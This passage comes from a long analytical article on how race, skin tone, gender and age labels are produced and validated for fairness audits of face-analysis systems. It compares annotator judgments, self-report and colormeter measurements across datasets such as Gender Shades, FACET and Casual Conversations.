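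The follow-up included a task unrelated to faces, in which 210 Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Accuracy differed by the worker's ethnicity there too, so a difference between groups of labellers need not come from how they see race. Haliburton and colleagues recommend recruiting varied labellers and recording their demographics, but expect face labels to carry stereotypes whoever assigns them. In their screening survey for the box-drawing task, 64% of respondents were White and 5% were Black. If FairFace's workers came from a similar pool, about seven in ten of its trios would have had a White majority.

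### Labels built on earlier impressions

*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval et al., 2026) adds demographic labels to a face detection benchmark that had none. A single annotator assigned one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes to the faces in 16,256 pictures. The annotator could also mark a face as undetermined or "other", which was the option for Native Americans, for instance. Moussi and colleagues removed every picture containing a face marked either way. About 71% of the remaining pictures are labeled White.

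Moussi and colleagues checked the labels with a procedure from FairFace. They used a face recognition model to turn each of the clearest faces into a list of numbers, then tested whether faces with similar numbers had the same label. Most did, and they claim only that this suggests the labels are coherent. An annotator who applied one stereotype throughout would also pass this test easily. With only one annotator, they could not calculate kappa. They preferred ethnicity to skin tone partly because EU law protects racial or ethnic origin, but their labels record how one person saw that origin. Their finding that a detector missed more Black faces applies to the people this annotator saw as Black.

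Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, needed labels for two datasets used to train software to estimate where a person is looking. They ran the FairFace classifier, then had a human annotator review its output. The annotator changed a label only when the classifier had made an apparent mistake, and marked the person's ethnicity "Unsure" when in doubt. A plausible but wrong label would therefore stay. The annotator saw the classifier's label before forming an opinion, and the votes of FairFace's workers influenced the labels in both datasets through the classifier.

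Akgül and colleagues left the "Unsure" cases out of their analysis. The larger dataset had 198,252 "Unsure" video frames, more than the 178,250 labeled "Afro-American". The audit found its largest gaps in comparisons involving Afro-American faces. It doesn't show whether the gaze software worked better or worse on the excluded faces, which were the hardest to classify.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which covers about 200 million people in web pictures, used the most steps to assign race labels. The researchers took the race labels on which a caption and three vision-language models agreed, trained a classifier on 25,000 of them per category and ran it over the whole collection. The classifier matched 87.4% of the race labels on held-out examples, but the three models had also agreed on those faces.

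A more demanding test compared the classifier with two human annotators on 648 pictures. Kappa between the classifier and the humans averaged 0.638, and kappa between the two humans was 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though they often disagreed. Even the figure for the two humans is probably too high, because the researchers used the classifier's labels to choose the pictures. When the researchers kept only the classifier's more confident race labels, the share of people labelled White rose further.

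Gender labels were more consistent. The LAION gender classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on its own test examples, and in the human check it never confused men with women. When most of the person was hidden, it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing, whereas the annotators chose "unclear". All of these figures measure agreement about apparent gender in two categories, not how often the label matches the gender the person would report.

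### The FairFace classifier against stated race

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used the FairFace classifier to label 56,000 artificial faces, after testing it on the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits. The study reports 97% accuracy for gender and 90% for race. The race figure covers only four classes (White, Black, Asian and "Others"), not FairFace's original seven. The researchers started with five classes, but the classifier did much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so they combined these with Middle Eastern faces.

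They argue that photographs do not contain enough information to tell the combined groups apart. As evidence, they measured the distances between the groups in the classifier's internal representation of generated faces, relative to the spread within each group. The distances were 5.96 to 7.02 between White, Black and Asian faces, but only 0.11 to 0.48 between Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. However, the classifier learned this representation from FairFace's labels, which workers assigned by two-out-of-three vote. The overlap could mean that the faces look alike or that the workers labeled them too inconsistently for the classifier to learn the difference.

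The Chicago database's race labels do come from the people pictured. Ma and colleagues, who maintain it, say that they recruited only people who identified with a single race, and that they know nothing else about the participants' racial backgrounds. *Registered report*, a later study of how people judge trustworthiness, also describes the labels as self-reported ethnicity. The study used only faces that raters had matched to that ethnicity more than 60% of the time.

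The 90% therefore does measure agreement with self-report, but under favourable conditions. The participants wore identical grey T-shirts and faced the camera against a white background. Recruitment left out people who identified with several races, the group that strangers on the dating site most often reduced to a single label. According to *The India Face Set*, which added 142 Indian faces to the database, all earlier participants were volunteers in the US. The classifier would probably match self-report less often on ordinary web photographs from around the world.

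A race classifier that agrees with self-reported race for 90% of people can still distort a fairness audit. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, a system fails on 1% of A and 5% of B, and the classifier assigns 10% of each group to the other. If the system fails on misclassified people as often as on the rest of their group, the measured gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. But if it fails on 14% of the misclassified members of B and 4% of the rest, the measured failure rates are 2.3% for A and 3.7% for B, a gap of 1.4 points. The classifier is 90% accurate in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from its accuracy alone how much the gap had shrunk.

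## Skin tone: raters, self-report and a skin colour meter

Auditors who distrust race labels can group faces by skin tone instead. Unlike race, skin tone is a physical trait that an instrument can measure, so researchers can compare raters' judgments of a photograph with a reading from the person's skin.

### Gender Shades and the Fitzpatrick scale

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They preferred skin tone to race because people in one racial category can have very different skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. They also chose it because default camera settings suit lighter skin, so darker faces are more likely to be badly exposed, which makes them harder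 for software to classify.

The labels use Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale from dermatology that runs from type I, skin that always burns in the sun and never tans, to type VI, deeply pigmented skin that never burns. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third annotator rated the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive labels. These are perceived labels, because nobody asked the politicians how their skin reacts to the sun or measured their skin. A rating from a photograph could easily be one type too high or too low, so Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I–III into "lighter" and types IV–VI into "darker". The table gives the share of each group that each program misclassified.

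| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Rating errors are unlikely to explain gaps of this size. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately chose countries at opposite ends of the skin tone range. About 570 of the 661 African politicians fell in the darker group, and about 590 of the 609 Europeans in the lighter one. Sorting the portraits by continent alone would have put 91% of the people in the same groups.

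The skin tone labels are also correlated with other differences between the parliaments, such as the quality of the portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the 437 South African politicians separately, because their portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and 91 of them had lighter skin. In that group, Microsoft's program misclassified the gender of 24% of the darker women and of nobody else. Even so, Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that dark skin might coincide with facial features or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the programs' training data.

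Other researchers soon took up the method. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) describe a series of papers that followed Gender Shades in using Fitzpatrick types to test face recognition and pedestrian detection, along with a proposal to report them for machine learning models in general. Annotators also labelled skin tone in Casual Conversations, a video dataset whose participants stated their own age and gender. In medicine, a Fitzpatrick type comes from the person's own answers or from a doctor's examination. Howard and colleagues argue that a type judged from a photograph is not a Fitzpatrick type.

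Relabelling the portraits with a newer skin tone scale would be difficult. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the organisation no longer supplies the images, because EU data protection law now covers many of them. It offers the three programs' original outputs instead.

### Three raters and the same photograph

Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, tested how consistently people assign Fitzpatrick types to photographs. Three raters independently labelled every picture in two sets of just under 1,000 mugshot-style pictures of African American men from MORPH, a dataset built for research on ageing.

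All three raters chose the same type for 36% of the pictures in one set and 31% in the other, and each chose a different type for 4% and 7%. From these figures, two raters agreed on average 56% of the time in the first set and 52% in the second. Krishnapriya and colleagues kept the majority answer, or the middle one when all three differed, so every picture received a label.

They then tried two ways to improve agreement. In the second round, the raters saw six example faces, one for each type, beside the picture. This made them no more consistent, and each rater still centred their ratings on a different part of the scale. In the third round, the raters also saw colour-corrected pictures. The men had stood in front of a standard grey background, so software could measure how far the background in each picture departed from that grey and rescale the picture's red, green and blue values to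 correct for it. Agreement improved only slightly. Every pair of raters was within one type of each other for at least 89% of the corrected pictures.

Chance could account for much of that agreement. Two raters choosing at random among all six types would be within one type of each other 44% of the time. If they chose at random among only three neighbouring types, which is plausible for a set of African American men, the figure would be 78%.

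Krishnapriya and colleagues also calculated a type from the pixels with the individual typology angle, a standard measure in skin research. It uses two colour coordinates, lightness (L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and yellowness (b*):

angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. At the same yellowness, a lightness of 40 gives an angle of −34°, which counts as dark. The skin type calculated from the angle matched the raters' consensus exactly for about 55% of the pictures and was within one type for at least 96%. The usual cut-offs between types fitted the pictures poorly, so Krishnapriya and colleagues set new ones for MORPH. These results therefore do not show how well the method would work on other photographs, and they say it remains untested on ordinary web images.

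### The Monk scale in five countries

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk Skin Tone scale to cover a wider range of skin than the Fitzpatrick scale. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested whether raters use it as Monk intended. Monk co-wrote the paper and supplied the reference labels, so the study measures raters' agreement with the scale's designer, not with skin measurements.

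The team photographed 19 people in different poses and lighting, completing each person's session within four hours so that their skin would not change. This gave 1,515 images and 31 videos. Monk chose the image that best represented each person's skin tone and approved its label. The team then picked a second image of each person in different lighting.

In a pilot, dermatologists tended to judge the skin under a person's clothes, which suits a clinic but was not the task. Five professional photographers in India and five in the US then rated both images, about a week apart. The median Indian rating was within one step of Monk's for 88.9% of the images, and the median American rating for 83.4%. The two groups differed significantly on three images. For one person, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. Three significant results are weak evidence of a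 regional difference, because the team tested each image separately and about two of 36 such tests would come out significant by chance.

The larger experiment used trained crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five workers from each country rating every image. Workers within a country agreed closely, scoring between 0.82 and 0.96 across countries and sets of images on a reliability coefficient where 1 is perfect. Ratings differed systematically between countries, but the median of all 25 ratings was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Ratings also differed systematically between countries for 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of ordinary photographs, though with that many faces even a small difference is statistically significant.

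Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters from each of at least five regions, ten in all, instead of the usual three. For well-lit pictures, they consider one rater per region enough. They based these numbers partly on the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

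At the lowest r for any country, 0.82, the formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for three raters and 0.98 for ten. That gain alone would hardly justify more than tripling the cost. Regional variation is a better reason for the advice, because the formula treats raters as interchangeable, but ten raters from one country would share its habits. If a system will serve one region, Schumann and colleagues suggest that raters from that region may be the better choice.

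### Fifty papers and an experiment

Few computer vision papers fully document how they label skin tone. *Skin Deep* (Barrett et al., 2023) reviewed 50 papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling process, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many faces had each tone. Of the other 41, which include *Gender Shades*, ten did not describe the process, eight did not name the scale and seven left it unclear who the annotators were. Four papers used racial terms for skin tones, and one of these used the categories "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

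The team then tested how three design choices affect the labels. They recruited 165 annotators in the US, 78% of them White, and gave each six images to rate. Each annotator used either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, ordered light to dark or dark to light, and saw either portraits or medical pictures of skin conditions with little or no face visible. Annotators marked the lightest and darkest tone they thought plausible on a continuous line. The team used the width of this range to measure each annotator's uncertainty, and the spread between annotators to measure disagreement.

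Annotators agreed more about portraits than about medical pictures, and the type of image was the only factor that significantly affected agreement. Average ratings on the two scales were positively correlated (R² between 0.66 and 0.72), and the choice of scale had no significant effect on agreement. Annotators who saw the scale running from dark to light generally gave narrower ranges, except for medical pictures rated on the Fitzpatrick scale.

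Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators may use clues about race in a face to settle on a skin tone. If so, the higher agreement on portraits partly reflects shared assumptions about what people of a given race look like. The experiment can't confirm this, because diseased skin may be harder to match to a swatch. The annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their ratings, but the sample included few dark-skinned annotators.

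### 345 people and a colormeter

To find out how well photographs capture skin tone, researchers need to directly measure the skin of the people in them. Howard and colleagues did this in May 2019 at the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. Of the 345 volunteers, 181 described themselves as Black and 164 as White.

Staff pressed a colormeter against each cheekbone. This calibrated device lights a tiny patch of skin with its own lamps and records the colour, so the lighting in the room does not matter. The team averaged the two readings into one lightness value. They also had three kinds of photograph of the same people:

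- pictures from nine camera systems, taken on the day of the reading
- pictures that various cameras had taken at the facility over the previous one to five years
- one portrait per person, which a trained operator took with a single webcam in front of a neutral grey background.

Software located the skin in each picture and averaged its lightness.

The first two kinds add up to about 18 pictures per person. Between the lightest and darkest of these, the lightness of the same face differed on average by 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers, while the averages of the two groups were only 13 units apart. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the gap between the two most extreme of 18 pictures is always much larger than the typical error. If the values were roughly normally distributed, a typical picture would be 10 or 11 units from that person's average,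 which is still almost as large as the difference between the groups.

Skin lightness measured from these pictures had a correlation of only 0.45 with the colormeter readings. Howard and colleagues call the pictures poorly controlled, but all were taken in one building with standard office lighting, so photographs from the web would probably give a lower correlation. Police photographs from the MEDS dataset varied somewhat less from picture to picture but were darker overall.

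Most of the variation came from the cameras. When the team used only same-day pictures and adjusted for each camera's average lightness, the correlation rose to 0.78. For the webcam portraits, they also used the grey background to correct for lighting, and the correlation reached 0.92. A photograph can therefore give a good estimate of relative skin tone if the photographer controls the camera and lighting and includes a known reference, but most face datasets have none of these controls.

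### A question about sunburn

The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type by choosing the description of burning and tanning that best matched their skin. Their answers were a poor indicator of skin tone.

Howard and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how well two self-reported labels, Fitzpatrick type and race, tracked the colormeter readings. Tau is 1 if two measures rank every pair of people in the same order and 0 if there is no association. It was 0.51 for Fitzpatrick type and 0.68 for race. Within each race group, the figure for Fitzpatrick type fell to 0.23. Most of the overall association for Fitzpatrick type arose because Black volunteers most often chose type VI and White volunteers most often chose type III.

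The answers may well have been accurate, because the question was about sunburn. Thomas Fitzpatrick designed the scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for White patients, and two people with equally light skin can burn differently. Dermatologists later added types V and VI for brown and dark skin. As *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* explains, types I to IV describe how skin reacts to the sun, while types V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Dermatologists have no standard way of asking the question. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, doctors asked patients how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen, then chose the type themselves.

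Race predicted lightness so well partly because the sample contained only Black and White volunteers, whose colormeter readings barely overlapped. Race would probably have predicted lightness less well if the sample had included Latino, Asian or mixed-heritage volunteers.

A question about colour works better. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024), the same research group had 1,747 people rate their own skin and took colormeter readings from their hands. The best-fitting statistical model explained 30% of the variation in Fitzpatrick answers, 57% in Monk scale ratings and 61% in ratings on a ten-point scale that the researchers had built from 2,517 earlier colormeter readings.

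Participants' matches of their own skin to swatches were also biased. At the same measured lightness, White participants placed themselves 1.2 steps lighter on the Monk scale than Black participants did. Showing the scale on a white background instead of grey made the answers 0.7 steps lighter.

### How a noisy label brings race into the results

Howard and colleagues then simulated an audit to see what poor skin tone data would do to its conclusions. They gave each of the 345 volunteers an invented face recognition score:

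score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

Age and lightness, as measured by the colormeter, were standardised. The formula did not include race, so a sound audit should show an effect of lightness but not of race.

The team drew 1,000 random samples from the volunteers and searched each for the combination of gender, age, lightness and race that best explained the scores. They compared statistical models using AIC, a standard criterion that penalises each additional variable. They ran the analysis twice, first with lightness from the colormeter readings and then with lightness from the photographs.

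| Source of lightness | Models that included lightness | Models that included race |
|---|---|---|
| Colormeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Poorly controlled photographs | 29.2% | 99.6% |

The 16.5% is about what chance would produce, because AIC admits an irrelevant variable roughly 16% of the time, but the 99.6% is a real distortion. In this sample, race alone accounts for 72% of the variation in colormeter lightness, while lightness from the photographs accounts for only about 20% (a correlation of 0.45). Race was therefore a better proxy for the volunteers' true lightness than the photographs were, and the procedure selected race. With the photographs, the estimated effect of lightness was 0.003, less than a third of the true 0.01. An auditor would have concluded that the system treated people differently because of race and that skin tone hardly mattered.

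The simulation shows only that real audits could make this mistake, but two published results that Howard and colleagues describe fit the pattern. In one, African American faces had a higher rate of false matches, where software mistakes two people for the same person, and skin tone judged by raters from the images did not explain the difference. In the other, from the Maryland laboratory, software more often failed to recognise Black volunteers as themselves, and lower skin reflectance, which the team measured under controlled conditions, explained this better than race did. The two studies covered different kinds of error, so the quality of the skin tone data may not be the reason they disagree.

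### The tone in the picture

One good objection to using the colormeter as the standard is that face recognition software works only from the image. If the software fails on dark images, the tone in the image may be the right variable, even if it differs from a colormeter reading of the person's cheek. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue for labelling skin tone instead of race, since computer vision works only with surface appearance. Schumann and colleagues say that self-reported labels suit a study of how a system treats people's own identities, while labels from annotators suit a study of how it performs across the range of appearances in its images.

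The simulation does not resolve this objection, because Howard and colleagues built their scores from the colormeter readings. If the scores had depended on the lightness of each image, the photographs would have been the accurate source and the colormeter readings would have been noisy.

But human ratings do not measure the tone of the image either. In their second experiment, Cook and colleagues showed 1,523 people photographs of eight volunteers, four Black and four White, each taken with one of three cameras. Faces from one camera were 21.7 units darker than those from another. The raters mostly allowed for this, and their ratings changed only as much as they would have for a difference of 2.4 to 3.9 units in actual skin lightness.

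The raters, however, rated Black volunteers about two steps darker than White volunteers with the same colormeter lightness, on both ten-point scales. On the Monk scale, this difference was equivalent to 17.6 units of lightness, more than the 13-unit gap between the race groups' averages in the earlier study. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this, although Black raters gave slightly lighter ratings overall. The lightness of the faces in the images did not differ by race in this way.

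The raters agreed closely, with reliability between 0.81 and 0.92, so an agreement check would not have revealed the bias. The bias could explain why the annotator of the invented photograph, who perceived the person as White, chose a lighter tone than the person did. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight faces, but its direction was the same for both pairs of faces with similar lightness.

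To study how image tone affects a system, an auditor can calculate the tone from the pixels. This will not show whether dark-skinned people fare worse, because the same person would change groups from one photograph to the next, and a dark-skinned person in bright light could count as lighter-skinned. Answering that question requires a label that stays with the person, and the webcam portraits suggest a way to get one without a colormeter.

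### Scales against instruments

More recent studies, mostly from medicine, have compared several methods on the same people. This matters in medicine because some pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are less accurate on dark skin. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 789 people and counted how many had "dark" skin under different definitions. For the instrument readings, they used the individual typology angle, where lower values mean darker skin.

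| Definition of "dark" | Share of the 789 people |
|---|---|
| Angle below −50° | 7% |
| Angle below −30° | 14% |
| Monk scale | 16% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| Fitzpatrick type as perceived by an observer | 26% |

A dataset's makers could therefore report almost four times as many dark-skinned people by using perceived Fitzpatrick types instead of the stricter instrument threshold. The Monk scale gave a result close to that of the more lenient instrument threshold. Lipnick and colleagues also found a wide range of skin tones within every self-reported race category, which supports Buolamwini and Gebru's reason for avoiding race labels.

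Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, compared two commercial instruments, Fitzpatrick types and a Pantone colour guide on the foreheads of 52 people. Self-reported Fitzpatrick type had an absolute correlation of 0.88 with one of the instruments, the Delfin SkinColorCatch, compared with about 0.69 for volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility. Some of this difference probably comes from recruitment, because the Canadian team specifically sought people with very light or very dark skin, and a wider spread of skin tones raises a correlation.

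The second device, the Nix Spectro 2, gave angles that were on average 36° lower than the Delfin's, enough to move many people into a darker category. One participant who reported type I, the lightest, received a reading that corresponds to type VI. Yet each device gave nearly the same result when the team repeated a measurement, and the two devices' angles had a correlation of 0.91. A constant offset does not affect a correlation, so the 0.92 for the Maryland portraits supports comparisons between people but not the absolute values.

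Whether a study meets a diversity requirement can depend on the instrument used. Draft US guidelines for testing pulse oximeters call for at least 12.5% of participants to have an angle below −50°. Nine of the 52 participants (17%) had an angle that low when measured with the Nix, but only 2 (4%) did when measured with the Delfin.

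## Age and gender: Casual Conversations, FACET and APPA-REAL

Researchers can check a skin tone label against a colormeter and an age label against a birth certificate, but they have no comparable check for gender. Passports record gender, but *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022) reports that only seventeen countries offered a non-binary option, so a passport can list a gender its holder does not identify with.

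For both versions of Casual Conversations, Meta paid people to record videos and asked them for their age and gender. For FACET, Meta's dataset of existing photographs, annotators instead judged age and gender from people's appearance.

| | Casual Conversations (2021) | Casual Conversations v2 (2023) | FACET (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 in five US cities | 5,567 in seven countries | 49,551 in 31,702 photographs |
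| Age | Self-reported | Self-reported | Perceived, in three groups |
| Gender | Self-reported: Male, Female, Other or N/A | Self-reported, with transgender, non-binary and free-text options | Perceived presentation |
| Skin tone | Perceived, eight raters | Perceived, on two scales | Perceived, three raters |
| Race | None | None | None |

### Asking 3,011 people

The participants in the first version of Casual Conversations were paid actors aged 18 to 85. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) reports that each participant recorded about 15 one-minute videos and agreed to the use of their likeness. For skin tone, eight raters chose a Fitzpatrick type for each person. An uncertain vote counted as half, and the type with the most votes became the label.

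The team used the labels to compare the five winners of a contest for software that detects deepfakes, videos with artificially altered faces. They measured log-loss, a penalty that grows when software is confident and wrong. The first-placed entry scored between 0.184 and 0.203 for the three age groups, 0.185 for women and 0.210 for men. By skin type, its scores ran from 0.147 for type I to 0.265 for type VI. The gap was therefore widest across skin type, which raters had labeled, while participants had reported their own age and gender.

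### Three people who chose "Other"

Only three participants (0.1%) chose "Other" as their gender. A transgender man who ticked "Male" got the same label as a cisgender man. The label "N/A" also covered both people who preferred not to answer and people whose answer the team removed while cleaning the data.

Hazirbas and colleagues reported that three age classifiers scored 67%, 83% and 100% on the "Other" gender group, compared with 38% to 54% overall. The test used two videos per person, so these scores probably correspond to four, five and six correct answers out of six.

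The same three people may have distorted a more important result. Hazirbas and colleagues found that gender classifiers were more than 20% less precise on skin types V and VI than on lighter skin. A label's precision is the share of faces given that label that belong to it. The classifiers could output only male or female, so their precision for "Other" and "N/A" was effectively zero. The published figures appear to be averages that weight each gender label present in a group equally, however few people have it.

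Suppose a classifier has 90% precision for both men and women in every group. If a group also contains people labelled "N/A", its average across labels is (90 + 90 + 0) / 3 = 60%. If another group contains people labelled "N/A" and one person labelled "Other", its average is (90 + 90 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 45%. The audit would show a 15-point gap between these groups, even though the classifier has the same precision for men and women in both.

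LightFace, the best of the three classifiers, fits this pattern. It scored 56–62% on each of skin types I to IV and 42% on types V and VI. By age, it scored 44% and 45% on the two younger groups and 60% on the oldest. This would happen if the three people who chose "Other" were all under 46 and had type V or VI skin. LightFace's overall score was also lower than its score for every age group, which would be impossible if the score were simply the share of correct answers.

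If this reading is right, LightFace's precision for men and women averaged about 90% on types I to IV and 84% on types V and VI. The gap would be about 7 points instead of 18. Darker-skinned people would still get worse results, but most of the published gap would come from how the study handled a rare answer.

### More options in seven countries

For version 2 of Casual Conversations, Meta recruited participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, Vietnam and the United States. The design paper proposed these gender options: cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary, "not stated above" with a text box, and "preferred not to say". "Cis" describes people whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth. The designers planned to define the terms for participants. They also dropped the word "Other" because survey guidelines warn that it can sound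 negative.

Participants could answer some of the questions in their preferred language, according to Meta's *Introducing Casual Conversations v2* (2023). *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) adds that every self-reported field was optional and that participants can withdraw their data at any time. Most participants identified as cis men or cis women. The longer list of gender options allowed other answers, but too few transgender or non-binary people took part for an audit to compare them.

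Participants reported seven attributes, including disability and physical features, and annotators labelled four, including skin tone and voice pitch. Annotators rated voices from the audio alone, so that a speaker's apparent gender would not influence the rating. Annotators who label faces cannot work this way, because the face they judge also shows features that might bias them.

Participants from different countries differ in age and gender as well as language. The median participant in India was 25, compared with 34 in the United States, and the Indian group had a much higher ratio of cis men to cis women. A difference in error rates between these two countries could therefore partly reflect age and gender.

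### Why version 2 did not ask for race

Hazirbas and colleagues chose not to record race. They cite Roth's argument that no single dimension of race is a person's "true" race, and note that countries define race and ethnicity differently. They also argue that visible attributes are a more accurate basis for testing vision and speech software. Since the dataset already recorded location, skin tone and language, they judged that race would add too little to justify collecting such sensitive information.

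Roth's argument does not support this conclusion very well, because if race has several dimensions, a dataset's documentation can specify which one its labels record. The design paper also calls gender a social construction that changes over time and between cultures, yet it recommends asking about gender and adding a text box for answers that do not fit.

The differences between countries are a better reason, because no single list of categories would suit both Brazil and Vietnam, and free-text answers from seven countries would be hard to combine. But Meta could have used a separate list for each country, as national censuses do.

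Location and language can replace race for some purposes. An auditor can tell dark-skinned Tamil speakers in India from dark-skinned Portuguese speakers in Brazil, even when they have the same skin tone label. This works less well within the United States, where people of different races often share a language and a city. If software failed more often on Black Americans than on equally dark-skinned Americans of South Asian descent, an auditor using version 2 would not be able to detect it.

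### FACET: people whom nobody can ask

In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) studied whether vision software recognises people equally well in everyday roles. They used photographs from an existing Meta collection, showing people in 52 categories such as nurses, guitarists and firefighters. They write that self-identification is preferable, but they could not ask the people in the photographs.

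Gustafson and colleagues argue that nobody can determine gender from an image and that trying to do so can harm people who are misgendered. FACET's annotators therefore labelled gender presentation, choosing whether a person had more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes or attributes outside the gender binary. They also sorted people into three rough age groups, younger (under 25), middle (25–65) and older (over 65). Gustafson and colleagues left out race because they do not consider it a visually salient category. FairFace's makers took the opposite view and split Asian faces into groups because they thought the groups looked distinct.

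FACET has no agreement figures for gender presentation or age, because each of those labels is one annotator's judgement. Only skin tone had several annotators per person, and the dataset includes how often they chose each tone instead of a consensus label or a kappa value.

To control quality, Meta trained annotators on examples its researchers had labelled, and only those who matched these labels often enough could start work. This removes careless annotators, but it also selects people who share the researchers' idea of what looks male, female, young or old. Meta recruited in six regions (North America, Latin America, the Middle East, Africa, Southeast Asia and East Asia) to include different perspectives, but annotators from some regions passed the training more often than those from others. Different views of appearance could be one reason, and language could be another, since most tasks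 required strong English.

FACET's annotators could answer that they were unable to determine an attribute, and did so for about 11% of people on gender presentation, 21% on age and 37% on skin tone. Uniforms and equipment seem to account for much of this. In the dataset, 38% of the astronauts, 24% of the firefighters and 23% of the motorcyclists have no gender presentation label, compared with 7% of the tennis players and 5% of the speakers. An audit by gender presentation therefore gives little information about how software handles people in helmets and protective clothing.

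Among people with labels, the audit found large gaps in some roles. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when they had more stereotypically female attributes, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they had more stereotypically male ones.

The results for people outside the gender binary are much less certain, because annotators gave that label to only 95 of the 49,551 people. In one test, software had to outline each person, and an outline counted if it overlapped the correct one by at least half. The software succeeded for 98% of people with more stereotypically male or female attributes and for 92% of those outside the binary. The 92% covers only 50 people, so the software failed on four, when a 98% success rate would predict one failure. At that rate, chance alone would produce four or more failures about 2% of the time. The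 gap may be real, but it depends on four people, each labeled from one annotator's impression.

### Stated gender and software with two answers

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial software that classifies gender on photographs of people who had stated their own. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, in seven groups of 350, whose owners had tagged them with a gender, such as #woman, #transman or #nonbinary. They ran the photographs through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

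On average, the services were right for 98.3% of the pictures tagged #woman and 97.6% of those tagged #man. They classified trans men as women up to 38% of the time. They misclassified everyone who identified as non-binary, agender or genderqueer, because the services could return only two genders.

The error rate for trans men is a measurement, and it could change with another service or another set of pictures. The 100% error rate follows from the list of possible outputs, so no amount of training data would lower it while the list stayed the same. The sample includes only people who chose to announce their gender in public. Hashtags are a form of self-report, but the first two groups may include transgender people who tagged their pictures #man or #woman.

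Os Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, objects to automatic gender recognition itself. Keyes reviewed research papers on the technology and found that nearly all treated gender as binary, while most treated it as fixed for life and visible in the body. Transgender people contradict all of these assumptions, so software based on the assumptions will misclassify them in particular. Better accuracy on the existing labels does not help, because the labels are based on the same assumptions. Keyes therefore recommends looking for alternatives to the technology.

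One argument for perceived labels is that some systems respond to appearance, whatever a person's identity. CLIP, for example, has no access to how a nurse identifies. If it fails on nurses with short hair and a beard, an auditor needs to know how the nurses look, and using their stated gender would make the comparison less clear. FACET's perceived labels suit this use. Hazirbas and colleagues similarly distinguish perceived gender from gender identity in the design paper for Casual Conversations version 2.

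The reply justifies recording presentation, but not treating it as gender. Suppose a gym opens its changing-room doors with a gender classifier. To find out whether the classifier locks out trans men, an auditor must know who is a trans man. If the auditor relied on annotators' labels instead, a trans man whom both the classifier and the annotators took for a woman would count as correctly classified. The audit would also count the non-binary person in the invented photograph as a woman, because the annotator perceived them as one.

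### Real age and apparent age in APPA-REAL

Researchers can compare strangers' guesses of a person's age with the person's real age. *Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) introduced APPA-REAL, a dataset that gives a real age and many guesses for each photograph. It contains 7,591 photographs of more than 7,000 people. The guesses came from a Facebook-based application, Mechanical Turk workers and AgeGuess, a website where people guess one another's ages.

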